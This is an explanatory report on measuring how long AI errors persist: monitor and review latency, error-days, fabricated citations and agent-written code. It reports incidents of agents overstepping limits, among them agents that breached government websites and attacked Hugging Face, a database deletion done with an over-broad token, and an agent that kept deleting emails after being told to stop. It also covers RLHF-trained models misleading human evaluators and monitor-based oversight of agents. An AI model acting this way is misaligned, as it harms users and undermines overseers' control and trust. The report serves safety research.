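OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs. It began that review after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The detection hazard was therefore probably close to zero until the review began, then rose sharply. The same review found activity on the websites of three other Australian government bodies. Treating the four detections as independent would make a survival estimate look more precise than it is, because all four depended on one decision to search.

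The first report of an error can also be incomplete. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. For this part of the incident, an accurate disclosure took more than two weeks longer than the first email.

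### Where the time goes when a monitor raises the alarm

AI companies increasingly use automated monitors to flag suspicious behaviour by their agents, and human reviewers then examine some of the flags. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose splitting the delay into three parts:

Time to review and patch = time from action to flag + time from flag to review + time from review to mitigation

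Another incident that OpenAI disclosed illustrates this. A monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly nine tenths of the total time passed after the review began. A monitor that was twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes.

The second part could become much longer if many flags arrived at once. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its staff manually review about 50 agent transcripts a week. At that pace, reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but latency measured in quiet weeks may still be a poor guide to latency in a crisis.

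This measure covers only behaviour that a monitor flags. The average time to review and patch can therefore look excellent even if the monitor misses the worst errors. A company would need to report that average alongside the share of planted errors that its monitors and reviewers miss, which Pistillo and colleagues also recommend.

### Counting steps instead of days

Days are a poor unit for comparing the detection latency of fast and slow workers' errors. Suppose the office's agent misreads the price of a parking permit and puts the wrong price in 40 letters a day. If someone notices after five days, the agent has sent 200 wrong letters. A clerk who made the same mistake but answered four permit enquiries a day would have sent 20. The latency is five days in both cases, but the agent has done ten times as much damage.

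Researchers can therefore count what the agent did before anyone recognised the error:

Latency in steps = number of the step at which someone recognises the error − number of the step at which it entered

A step might be a message, a search or a command. Many steps change nothing outside the agent's notes, so it also helps to count separately the actions that do, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

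*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows why the unit used to measure an error's duration matters. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner's, sent the question to someone else and then waited for a reply. It was still waiting 81 turns later, when the run ended after 22 minutes. The error therefore lasted more than 81 turns, but after the renaming only one action, the misdirected message, affected anything outside the agent.

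They also studied 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. A median of 5.5 steps then passed before the failure became visible in a final answer or the run ended. The mean was 17.9 steps and the longest gap was 126, so a few errors lasted far longer than most.

The 5.5-step figure is not a median detection latency, because in 66 of the 95 runs nothing clearly flagged a deviation before the end. The latency in those runs is censored, and a person reading the final answer might have taken much longer to see the mistake. The study also included only failed runs, which biases latency upward by leaving out errors that agents caught quickly and repaired in runs that succeeded.

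In 68 of the 95 runs, a message or search result contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents acted on this evidence in only seven. Even when agents noticed that something was wrong and changed their plans, they never fully removed the original error. For example, an agent stuck in a loop might try a different action but keep the false belief that had caused the loop. A study that measured time only until the first warning would have counted some of these errors as detected while they were still doing damage.

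Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs and had no human annotations of the same kind to check it against. They compared the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive in the same run. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the error earlier, often because a false assumption was already in the plan before an agent acted on it. Human annotators would therefore probably produce somewhat different latencies.

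### Failures that leave no time

Early detection helps only if someone can still do something about the error. For actions that become irreversible after a certain time, a more useful measure than the median is:

Share detected in time = errors found before the effect becomes irreversible ÷ all errors acted on

If enquirers have 30 days to reverse a decision, the office finds 18 of its 45 errors in time, or 40%. The nine errors found on day 60 count as failures, although they would raise a simple detection rate.

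Sometimes there is too little time for anyone to respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. The agent used an access token that the company had issued for managing internet domains but that also allowed data to be deleted. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's production database and all the backups stored with it.

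A monitor that takes 15 minutes to raise a flag would be 100 times too slow for this. Even a person watching the screen would have had trouble reading the command and stopping it in time. Reducing detection latency is the wrong goal for such actions. Besides requiring approval for irreversible steps, a company could limit what each token allows, or keep deleted data for a day so that even a 15-minute monitor would leave time to restore it.

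People can also detect a failure immediately and still be unable to stop it. In another case from the same paper, an AI safety researcher at Meta saw an agent start deleting emails from her inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. The detection latency was close to zero, so only measuring the time until the deletions stopped would have captured the problem.

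### What incident databases show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew these cases from a larger study of 695 incidents in two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They read the news reports behind each incident and sorted the failures into 12 types. Two of these types concern detection and timing:

| Type of failure | All 695 incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
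|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

In low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the system's contributions, for example by reading a chatbot's answers. In high-autonomy incidents, the system made and carried out decisions itself. An incident could belong to several types, so adding the two rows could count some incidents twice.

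The Deloitte report is one of the 152 undetected failures. Another involved Lovable, a tool that builds websites from users' descriptions. Its agent wrote a security check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

"Undetected" here means that nobody noticed the error in time. Someone eventually noticed all 152 errors, or they would not be in the databases, so the 22% can't be used to estimate the share of errors that are never detected.

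The difference between the autonomy levels in the second row fits the idea that agents can finish an action before anyone can react. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the sizes of these counts, because the counts depend on what journalists and others chose to report. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

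The study missed some incidents even within the databases. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their searches had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the study. This implies that they missed about 230 in total, roughly a quarter of all eligible incidents. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the list of types may be fairly complete even though the counts are not.

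A more serious problem for measuring latency is that an error can enter a database only after someone has found it. If the invented office kept a database of known errors, on day 90 it would contain 27 entries with a median latency of 20 days, with no sign that 18 slower cases were missing. The Kaplan–Meier estimate can't correct for this, because calculating it requires the number of errors still undetected.

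Such a database can also create a false trend. Suppose the office sends a second batch of letters 60 days after the first, with the same errors and the same pattern of detection. On day 90, the first batch contributes 27 known errors with a mean latency of 28.3 days. The second batch is only 30 days old, so it contributes 18 errors with a mean of 12.5 days. The office seems to have more than halved its detection time, although it finds errors no faster than before. Any database that includes recent incidents has this problem, because a recent error can appear only if someone found it quickly.

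Incident records also lack most of the dates needed to calculate a latency. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach under a single date, 18 June 2026. The summary includes OpenAI's notification to the government, but not its date. A reader could not calculate the 54 days before OpenAI knew or the 29 days before it told the agency from this entry.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also point out that neither database records how autonomously the system was working, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without this information, researchers can't tell whether people failed to notice an error or never had time to act on it.

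To avoid these problems, a study of detection latency should start from a sample of outputs instead of known incidents. The office could randomly select letters from a year ago and check each against the original records. For every wrong letter, researchers would look for the date someone first recognised the error. If nobody had, they would treat the latency as censored on the day of the audit, because their own discovery doesn't show how long the error would otherwise have lasted. They could then correct the letter at once instead of leaving the enquirer misinformed for the sake of the measurement.

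## Fabricated references and faulty code in real use

Few organisations record when a wrong answer entered their work or who first noticed it, so finding out how long an error lasted usually takes an investigation. Scientific papers and software are easier to study because papers pass through moderation, peer review and publication on known dates, and software projects keep a history of every change. Researchers have used these records to follow large numbers of errors through the checks used in practice.

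### Counting references to works that don't exist

Language models sometimes make up references, giving a plausible title and authors for a work that doesn't exist. Anyone can search for a cited work, and whether it exists is a matter of fact. Most other errors in a scientific paper take an expert to recognise, and experts may disagree about them.

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five automatic checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which were fabricated or wrong in some other way. One of them, RefChecker, flagged 32 of those 33, but also 36 of the 71 correct references. Such tools can misread PDF files, and the databases they search have gaps. If one reference in 400 were fabricated, then at these rates fewer than one in 200 of RefChecker's flags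 would point to a fabricated reference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by estimating a total instead of judging each reference. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review). An automatic search matched 95.1% of the references to a known work. The researchers then removed references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles, and looked up the remaining 1.54% in Google Scholar.

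Some of the references that remained unmatched were real works that no database listed. But such failures had happened at a fairly steady rate until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues treated only the increase since then as fabricated. In essence:

Estimated share fabricated = share of references unmatched now − share unmatched before language models were in wide use

By August 2025 this share was 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few fabricated references among many real ones.

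The estimate assumes that ordinary search failures stayed as common as before. If databases had become slower to list new works, some of the increase would come from real references. The estimate could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. A fabricated reference that authors had copied from one another could therefore count as genuine.

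### What moderation and peer review let through

The persistence rate is the share of errors present before a check that are still present after it:

Persistence rate = errors still present after the check ÷ errors present before it

In the invented office, 60 of the 100 wrong drafts passed review, so the persistence rate was 60%. This equals the false acceptance rate because reviewers accepted or rejected whole drafts. The two rates can differ for a scientific paper, because an author may cut a paragraph that contains a fabricated reference without anyone noticing that the reference was fabricated.

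Zhao and colleagues measured how often fabricated references get through arXiv's moderation, in which moderators and screening software decide which manuscripts to post. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references passed moderation. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the other 21.2% by rejecting manuscripts for other faults.

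The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Any real but unlisted works among the traced references would raise this figure, because authors have no reason to remove them. If a fifth of the traced references were real and all of those remained, about 82% of the fabricated ones would have remained too.

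It would also help to know what share of real references disappeared between preprint and publication. If authors dropped 10% of them during ordinary revision, such revision could also explain most of the 14.7% drop in fabricated references, and peer review would have removed very few.

Multiplying two rates gives the share of errors that pass both checks only if the second rate describes the errors that survived the first check. The two rates here therefore can't be multiplied to conclude that 67% of fabricated references get through both moderation and journal review. If a supervisor in the invented office reads the 60 wrong drafts that reviewers accepted and stops 12 of them, her persistence rate is 80%, and 60% × 80% correctly gives the 48% of wrong drafts that remain.

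The two rates from Zhao and colleagues cover different sets of papers. The 78.8% covers manuscripts submitted to arXiv, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, many of which never appear in a journal. The 85.3% covers only biology preprints that a journal eventually published, so it leaves out any that journals rejected. To find a combined rate, researchers would have to follow one set of submissions through both checks.

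Peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, also let fabricated references through. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 of them from 53 accepted papers, each reviewed by three to five experts. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found the references by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and checking the software's flags by hand.

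These numbers don't give a persistence rate, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. If the same papers had contained 110 fabricated references at submission, 91% survived. If they had contained 1,000, only 10% did. They also don't show how often reviewers looked at a reference and were fooled. One citation listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", which suggests that nobody had read it closely. Others would have survived a quick check, since 33 of the 100 had a working identifier or link that led to a different, real paper. (Ansari also reports that every citation combined at least two kinds of deception, but he had assigned two categories to each one as part of his method.)

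Checking references after peer review can still catch some of these errors. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited non-existent works.

### Uncorrected and undetected errors

Once a paper is out, the next question is whether anyone corrects it. Topaz and colleagues addressed this in an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They searched about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of these papers by the time of the audit. (The article prints the number of references as 4,406, but other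 accounts give 4,046.)

Someone may already have noticed the fabricated reference in a paper classed as "no action". A reader may have spotted it and told no one. The publisher may still have been investigating it, or may have decided that one false reference didn't justify a correction.

In a commentary on the audit, two former editors of medical journals argued for retracting papers that contain fabricated references. But Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction might be more proportionate when a paper has only one or two and they don't affect its findings. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. A journal that shares Topaz's view might fix such errors slowly or not at all, even if readers reported them quickly.

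Many of the affected papers had also been out for only a short time when they were audited. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. If journals published at an even pace, about three quarters of the affected papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, and some were only weeks old at the audit. A correction rate would be more informative if researchers followed every paper for the same length of time, such as one year.

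Researchers could measure detection latency by searching letters to the editor, public comments on the paper and publishers' correspondence for the date someone first questioned each reference.

Topaz and colleagues' audit found a far lower rate of fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their 2025 figure works out to roughly one fabricated reference in 12,500. Zhao and colleagues estimated one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025.

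Part of the gap arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for published work. They left out another 28.5 million that had neither, and a made-up work is likely to have no identifier. But if a third of fabricated references in medicine have a working identifier, as at NeurIPS, leaving out those without one would explain only about a threefold difference, and the gap is more than thirtyfold. Practical Neurology also notes that the audit's validation estimated precision but not recall (the catch rate). The audit's count is therefore best read as a minimum, while the higher estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary search failures stayed constant.

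Correcting a paper doesn't remove copies of its errors. Ansari found that one of the fabricated NeurIPS references had also appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint. The preprint's authors corrected it in later versions, but it still turned up in the NeurIPS paper. Ansari suggests that a language model had learned the reference from its training data, though an author could also have copied it directly. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but that don't seem to exist. Someone who searches for a reference's title may find such an entry and conclude that the work is real.

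### Tracing faults in software

Researchers can detect a fabricated reference by searching for it in a library catalogue and finding no entry. Software has no equivalent catalogue, so they infer that code was faulty from what developers later did to it. Developers save each change as a "commit", which records who changed which lines and when. They propose a group of commits to a project as a "pull request", which the project can accept by merging it into the main code.

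| Later event | Why it may indicate a fault | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reverts the change | Developers often undo a change that causes problems | They may undo it because plans changed, or fix a fault without undoing anything |
| Someone rewrites or deletes the lines | The original lines may have been wrong | The new lines may just add a feature |
| Someone fixes a bug, and researchers trace it to the change | The fix identifies a fault in earlier code | The tracing may blame the wrong change, and it can't find bugs that nobody has fixed |

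The usual method for tracing a bug is the SZZ algorithm, which *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes. It first finds a commit that fixed a bug, for example from a bug number in the commit's message. It then finds the earlier commits that introduced the lines the fix changed, ignoring blank lines, comments and formatting, and treats those commits as the suspected source of the bug.

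The time from the suspected commit to the fix includes both the time taken to detect the bug and the time taken to repair it. If the project keeps dated bug reports, researchers can use the date of the first report instead of the date of the fix.

Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it often gives the wrong commit. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) cite a test of the version of the tracing method they used. That version identified 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced one.

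Such mistakes can hide a real difference between two groups. Suppose 10% of one group's pull requests introduce a bug and 5% of the other's do. A tool that catches 67% of these and wrongly flags 8% of the rest would flag about 14% of the first group's pull requests and 11% of the second's, making a twofold difference look much smaller.

### What happens to code written by agents

Three studies from 2026 compared code from AI coding agents with human-written code in public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. All three used the AIDev collection of pull requests, so their samples are not independent. They followed only merged code, which had already passed whatever review the project required.

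Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. They wanted to test the concern that developers soon have to rewrite agents' code. As with undetected errors, lines that nobody had changed by the end were censored, so they used survival analysis. Their main result is a hazard ratio, which here means:

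Hazard ratio = chance per day that someone changes an agent's line ÷ chance per day that someone changes a human's line in the same project

On any given day, developers were about 17% less likely to change an agent's line than a human's (a ratio of 0.83). By the end they had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of humans' lines. These figures give every pull request the same weight, however many lines it added. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the ratio was 0.91, with a margin of error that included 1, meaning no difference. The result therefore depends partly on whether the question is about a typical pull request or a typical line.

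The lower rate of change in agents' code came mainly from two agents, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Agents' and humans' lines changed at almost the same rate in the first two weeks, and the gap was widest after 90 days. Developers would probably find obvious faults early, so the gap is weak evidence that agents' code had fewer obvious faults.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. The table's count of human pull requests is calculated by subtraction.

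| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from the human rate. Codex wrote about three quarters of the agents' pull requests, so an average over all the agents would mostly reflect Codex and obscure Devin's higher rate.

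The Codex and human pull requests come partly from different projects, which makes their revert rates harder to compare. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also contained 9,750 agent pull requests. The table includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of those must have come from other projects, which may revert changes less often for reasons unrelated to AI.

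Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit with a revert-style message changed the file that the pull request had changed most. This misses code that a developer rewrote without such a message. It may also count reverts of someone else's change to the same file, which would make every rate in the table too high, especially for files that change often.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used bug tracing to compare 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from humans in popular Python projects. They divided the time each project had used agents into four equal periods. In every period, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the humans' contained a commit that was identified as the cause of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, when it was still very small.

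The agents' rate also fell between the second and third periods. The researchers suggest that developers had become better at checking agents' work or that the agents had improved. But data collection stopped in November 2025, so developers had less time to find and fix bugs in the later pull requests, which alone could lower the rate. This affects the comparison with humans less, because the researchers chose human pull requests from the same projects and calendar quarters.

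Other studies found that agents' code needed more repairs than human code. In one cited by Rahman and colleagues, 3.68% of agents' pull requests were fixed by another pull request within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of humans'. In another, agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. These findings could be compatible with a low revert rate, because developers may patch an agent's change instead of undoing it.

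Uncertainty about who wrote the code affects all of these comparisons. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods and found 850,157 commits linked to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching only for the agent's own account found 3.3% of them, so some "human" code in these studies may be the work of agents that left no obvious trace. Conversely, Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents and judged that humans had made all the substantive changes in 6% and shared the work with an agent in another 22%. This mixing tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

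### What a low revert rate can mean

A low revert rate may mean that the code is good. It may also mean that the code is faulty but nobody uses it or has noticed the fault yet.

Suppose three projects each merge 1,000 changes from an agent and revert only those in which someone finds a fault:

| | Good code | Little-used code | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 60 | 400 | 400 |
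| Changes in regular use | 900 | 120 | 900 |
| Reverted by day 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reverted by day 365 | 55 | 52 | 300 |

All three projects have a 5% revert rate after 90 days. A longer follow-up would reveal the late detection, but the first two projects would still look almost the same after a year.

To tell those two apart, researchers could audit a random sample of the changes that nobody has reverted. On day 90, a sample of 100 would contain about one faulty change in the project with good code and about 37 in each of the others. They would also need usage records, such as logs of how often each part of the program runs, to see whether the remaining faults are in code that people depend on, and so how much harm they could do.

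Rahman and colleagues' data offer some indirect evidence about use. Of the lines written by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 35.6% were in files that test other code, compared with 24.1% of the human lines. Developers tend to go longer before changing test files. Adjusting for the kind of file and for each file's history moved the hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.88, so the kind of file explains only part of the difference.

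Rahman and colleagues also looked for signs of late detection. If agents' code survived only because its faults took longer to appear, a larger share of the eventual changes to it should be bug fixes. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference too small to support this explanation. However, these figures exclude faults that nobody had found by the end of 2025. The researchers identified bug fixes from keywords in commit messages and did not check the results by hand.

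Public projects rarely publish usage records, but a company could collect them for its own software. It could link each fix to the change that caused the fault, the first report of the problem and the number of times the faulty code had run by then. For faults that people notice and fix, the company could then distinguish slow detection from slow repair.

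## Combining the measures to compare systems

Multiplying the measures for each step gives a single figure for comparing AI systems, which can rank them differently from accuracy.

### Error-days

Error-days = wrong outputs × false acceptance rate × action rate × mean undetected time

An error-day is one day on which one error is in effect and nobody has recognised it. For the invented office, the total is 100 × 60% × 75% × 53 days, or 2,385 error-days. Like the 53-day mean, this total covers only the first 90 days after each action.

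The office's system is system A, and a second invented system, B, drafts answers to the same 1,000 enquiries. Only 40 of B's drafts are wrong, but the mistakes are hard to spot. Reviewers accept 36 of the wrong drafts, and 32 lead to an action. People find four of these 32 errors on day 10, and the other 28 are still undetected on day 90.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
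| False acceptance rate | 60% | 90% |
| Action rate | 75% | 89% |
| Wrong outputs acted on | 45 | 32 |
| Mean undetected time within 90 days | 53 days | 80 days |
| Error-days within 90 days | 2,385 | 2,560 |

System B makes 60% fewer errors but leaves 7% more error-days. The ranking by error-days depends on how long the office tracks the errors. Within 30 days, A has 1,035 error-days and B has 880, because B has fewer errors in effect. After day 72, B has more error-days than A, and the gap grows for as long as the remaining errors stay unfound.

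A gap of 175 error-days could also easily be due to chance. Most of each total comes from a few errors that nobody found, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±1,250 error-days. The office would need about 50,000 drafts from each system to distinguish a 7% gap from chance. With 1,000 drafts from each, it could conclude only that B's lower error rate has not produced a visible drop in undetected error.

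The formula is exact only if each rate is calculated from the errors that passed the step before and the mean time comes from errors that someone acted on. If the office instead estimated the false acceptance rate from planted errors, of which its reviewers catch 60%, it would get a rate of 40% and a total for A of 1,590 error-days, which is a third too low. If it applied A's rates to B, it would predict 954 error-days for B, little more than a third of the true total.

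### How accuracy affects acceptance

People may check less when they know that a system is usually right. In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applications described real people whose ability an international skills survey had measured, so the recruiters' judgements could be checked. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time or one that was right about 75% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and had practised with it.

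Recruiters did better with either imperfect AI than with no AI. Those with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, spent longer on each application and followed the AI less often.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua scored decisions as right or wrong. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary of the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking" without mentioning this. The two AIs also used different algorithms, so one AI's mistakes may have been easier to notice than the other's. The experiment measured how often recruiters followed the AI as an agreement fraction, not a false acceptance rate.

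The false acceptance rate can also change when accuracy doesn't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a common training method that rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. The training did not make the model better at reading-comprehension questions or programming tasks. But human evaluators, who had a few minutes for each answer, wrongly approved more of its answers, and their false acceptance rate (the paper's "false positive rate") rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the earlier version. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

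Two models give theoretical reasons to expect such results. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* includes a model in which people save effort by following an AI that is usually right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives another, in which a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. In that model, the outcome also depends on how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and on how the person combines the two.

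Lijo derives a related prediction for reviewers who know the AI's error rate and check just enough to minimise the total time lost to checking and errors. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but wastes ten hours if it gets through. These reviewers would let about 0.85% of drafts go out wrong, whether the AI made errors in 2% of drafts or 30%. A more accurate AI would save checking time, but it would reduce the number of errors that get through only if its error rate fell below 0.85%. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

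Systems with similar accuracy can also differ in how easy it is to tell which outputs need checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and a review policy determined which answers went to a clinician. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% correct, a clinician would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of about 96 reviews per 1,000 answers.

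Chatrath and colleagues chose each policy on one set of cases and tested it on another, which kept them from picking a policy just because it happened to suit the test cases. However, they assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time and did not observe any clinicians. If clinicians accepted more errors from one system than from the other, the review each system needs would change.

### When severe errors are found sooner

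Error-days give a wrong greeting the same weight as a wrong drug dose. One remedy is to include severity, as Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, do in a similar formula:

Expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average loss when harm occurs

This formula has no separate term for time, so any harm from late detection has to be included in the average loss. It also assumes that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails.

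Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. They assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, then work backwards from the actual loss to a 98% chance of failure. But no one can tell from a single accident how likely it was, so their estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the loss by 83% rests on assumed probabilities.

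Multiplying by average severity also gives the wrong total if severe errors last for more or less time than minor ones. Suppose nine of the office's 45 errors each do 10 units of harm per day and the other 36 each do 1 unit, an average of 2.8. Multiplying 2,385 error-days by 2.8 gives 6,678 units. If people found the nine severe errors on day 5, the true total is 2,790. If those nine were still unfound on day 90, it is 9,675.

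The solution is to multiply before adding:

Weighted error-days = sum over all errors of (harm per day × days undetected)

This works for harm that builds up, such as a repeated overcharge. An error that does all its damage at once, such as a missed appeal deadline, needs to be counted as a fixed amount of harm.

### Correct drafts and the cost of review

Error-days also leave out the benefit of correct drafts and the time lost when reviewers reject them. Reviewers reject 85 of system A's drafts, 45 of them correct. Suppose they reject 14 of system B's drafts, ten of them correct, and that each rejected draft takes 30 minutes to rewrite. Rewriting then takes 2,550 minutes for A and 420 for B. With A, the office spends 2,130 more minutes on rewriting but has 175 fewer error-days, so A is better only if avoiding an error-day is worth more than about 12 minutes of staff time.

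Other cost formulas can leave out the errors that reviewers miss. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, adds the cost of human review to a penalty for errors in steps that nobody reviewed, which treats every reviewed step as free of error. In the invented office, where people review every draft, the penalty would be zero even though 60 wrong drafts get through. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviewing US food-benefit payments, more realistically assumes that reviewers spend time on false alarms and sometimes fail to correct real errors.

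Lijo avoids choosing a price for errors by calculating the price at which the decision would change:

Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task that get through

Lijo applied this to the consulting experiment in which GPT-4 handled the task badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 11.5 minutes less on average than those without AI (26.2 instead of 37.7) but gave 0.245 more wrong answers per task. Using AI therefore saved them time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. For consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview, the break-even time was about 49 minutes.

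### Checking less on a false track record

Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, published in October 2026, also tested what happens when reviewers believe that a system is more reliable than it is. The reviewers were all separate runs of one language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people, and a smaller model drafted the briefs.

Each brief gave nine figures from company filings, and some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source of each figure. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. The true error rate was 30%, and Lijo gave the reviewer either this rate or a false rate of 3%, with the same 40 drafts each time.

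| | Told 30% | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookup | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Briefs that reached the client with a wrong figure | 0% | 22.5% |

Of all drafts, 30% were wrong and 22.5% were both wrong and accepted. This means nine of the 12 wrong drafts were accepted, a false acceptance rate of 75%. The false track record reduced checking by 21 minutes per draft. If each accepted error wastes 600 minutes, those errors add 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 114 minutes. Checking less would have saved time overall only if each accepted error wasted less than about 95 minutes.

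The reviewer made a sensible choice given the 3% error rate it had been told. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while the expected loss from checking nothing would be only 3% × 600, or 18 minutes. At the true error rate, that expected loss is 180 minutes. The loss therefore came from the false error rate and not from a failure to weigh checking time against expected losses. The reviewer also read the evidence correctly, since it corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error.

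In a third version, Lijo gave the 3% rate but told the reviewing model to treat the drafter's track record as unverified. This warning did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified but did not check anything.

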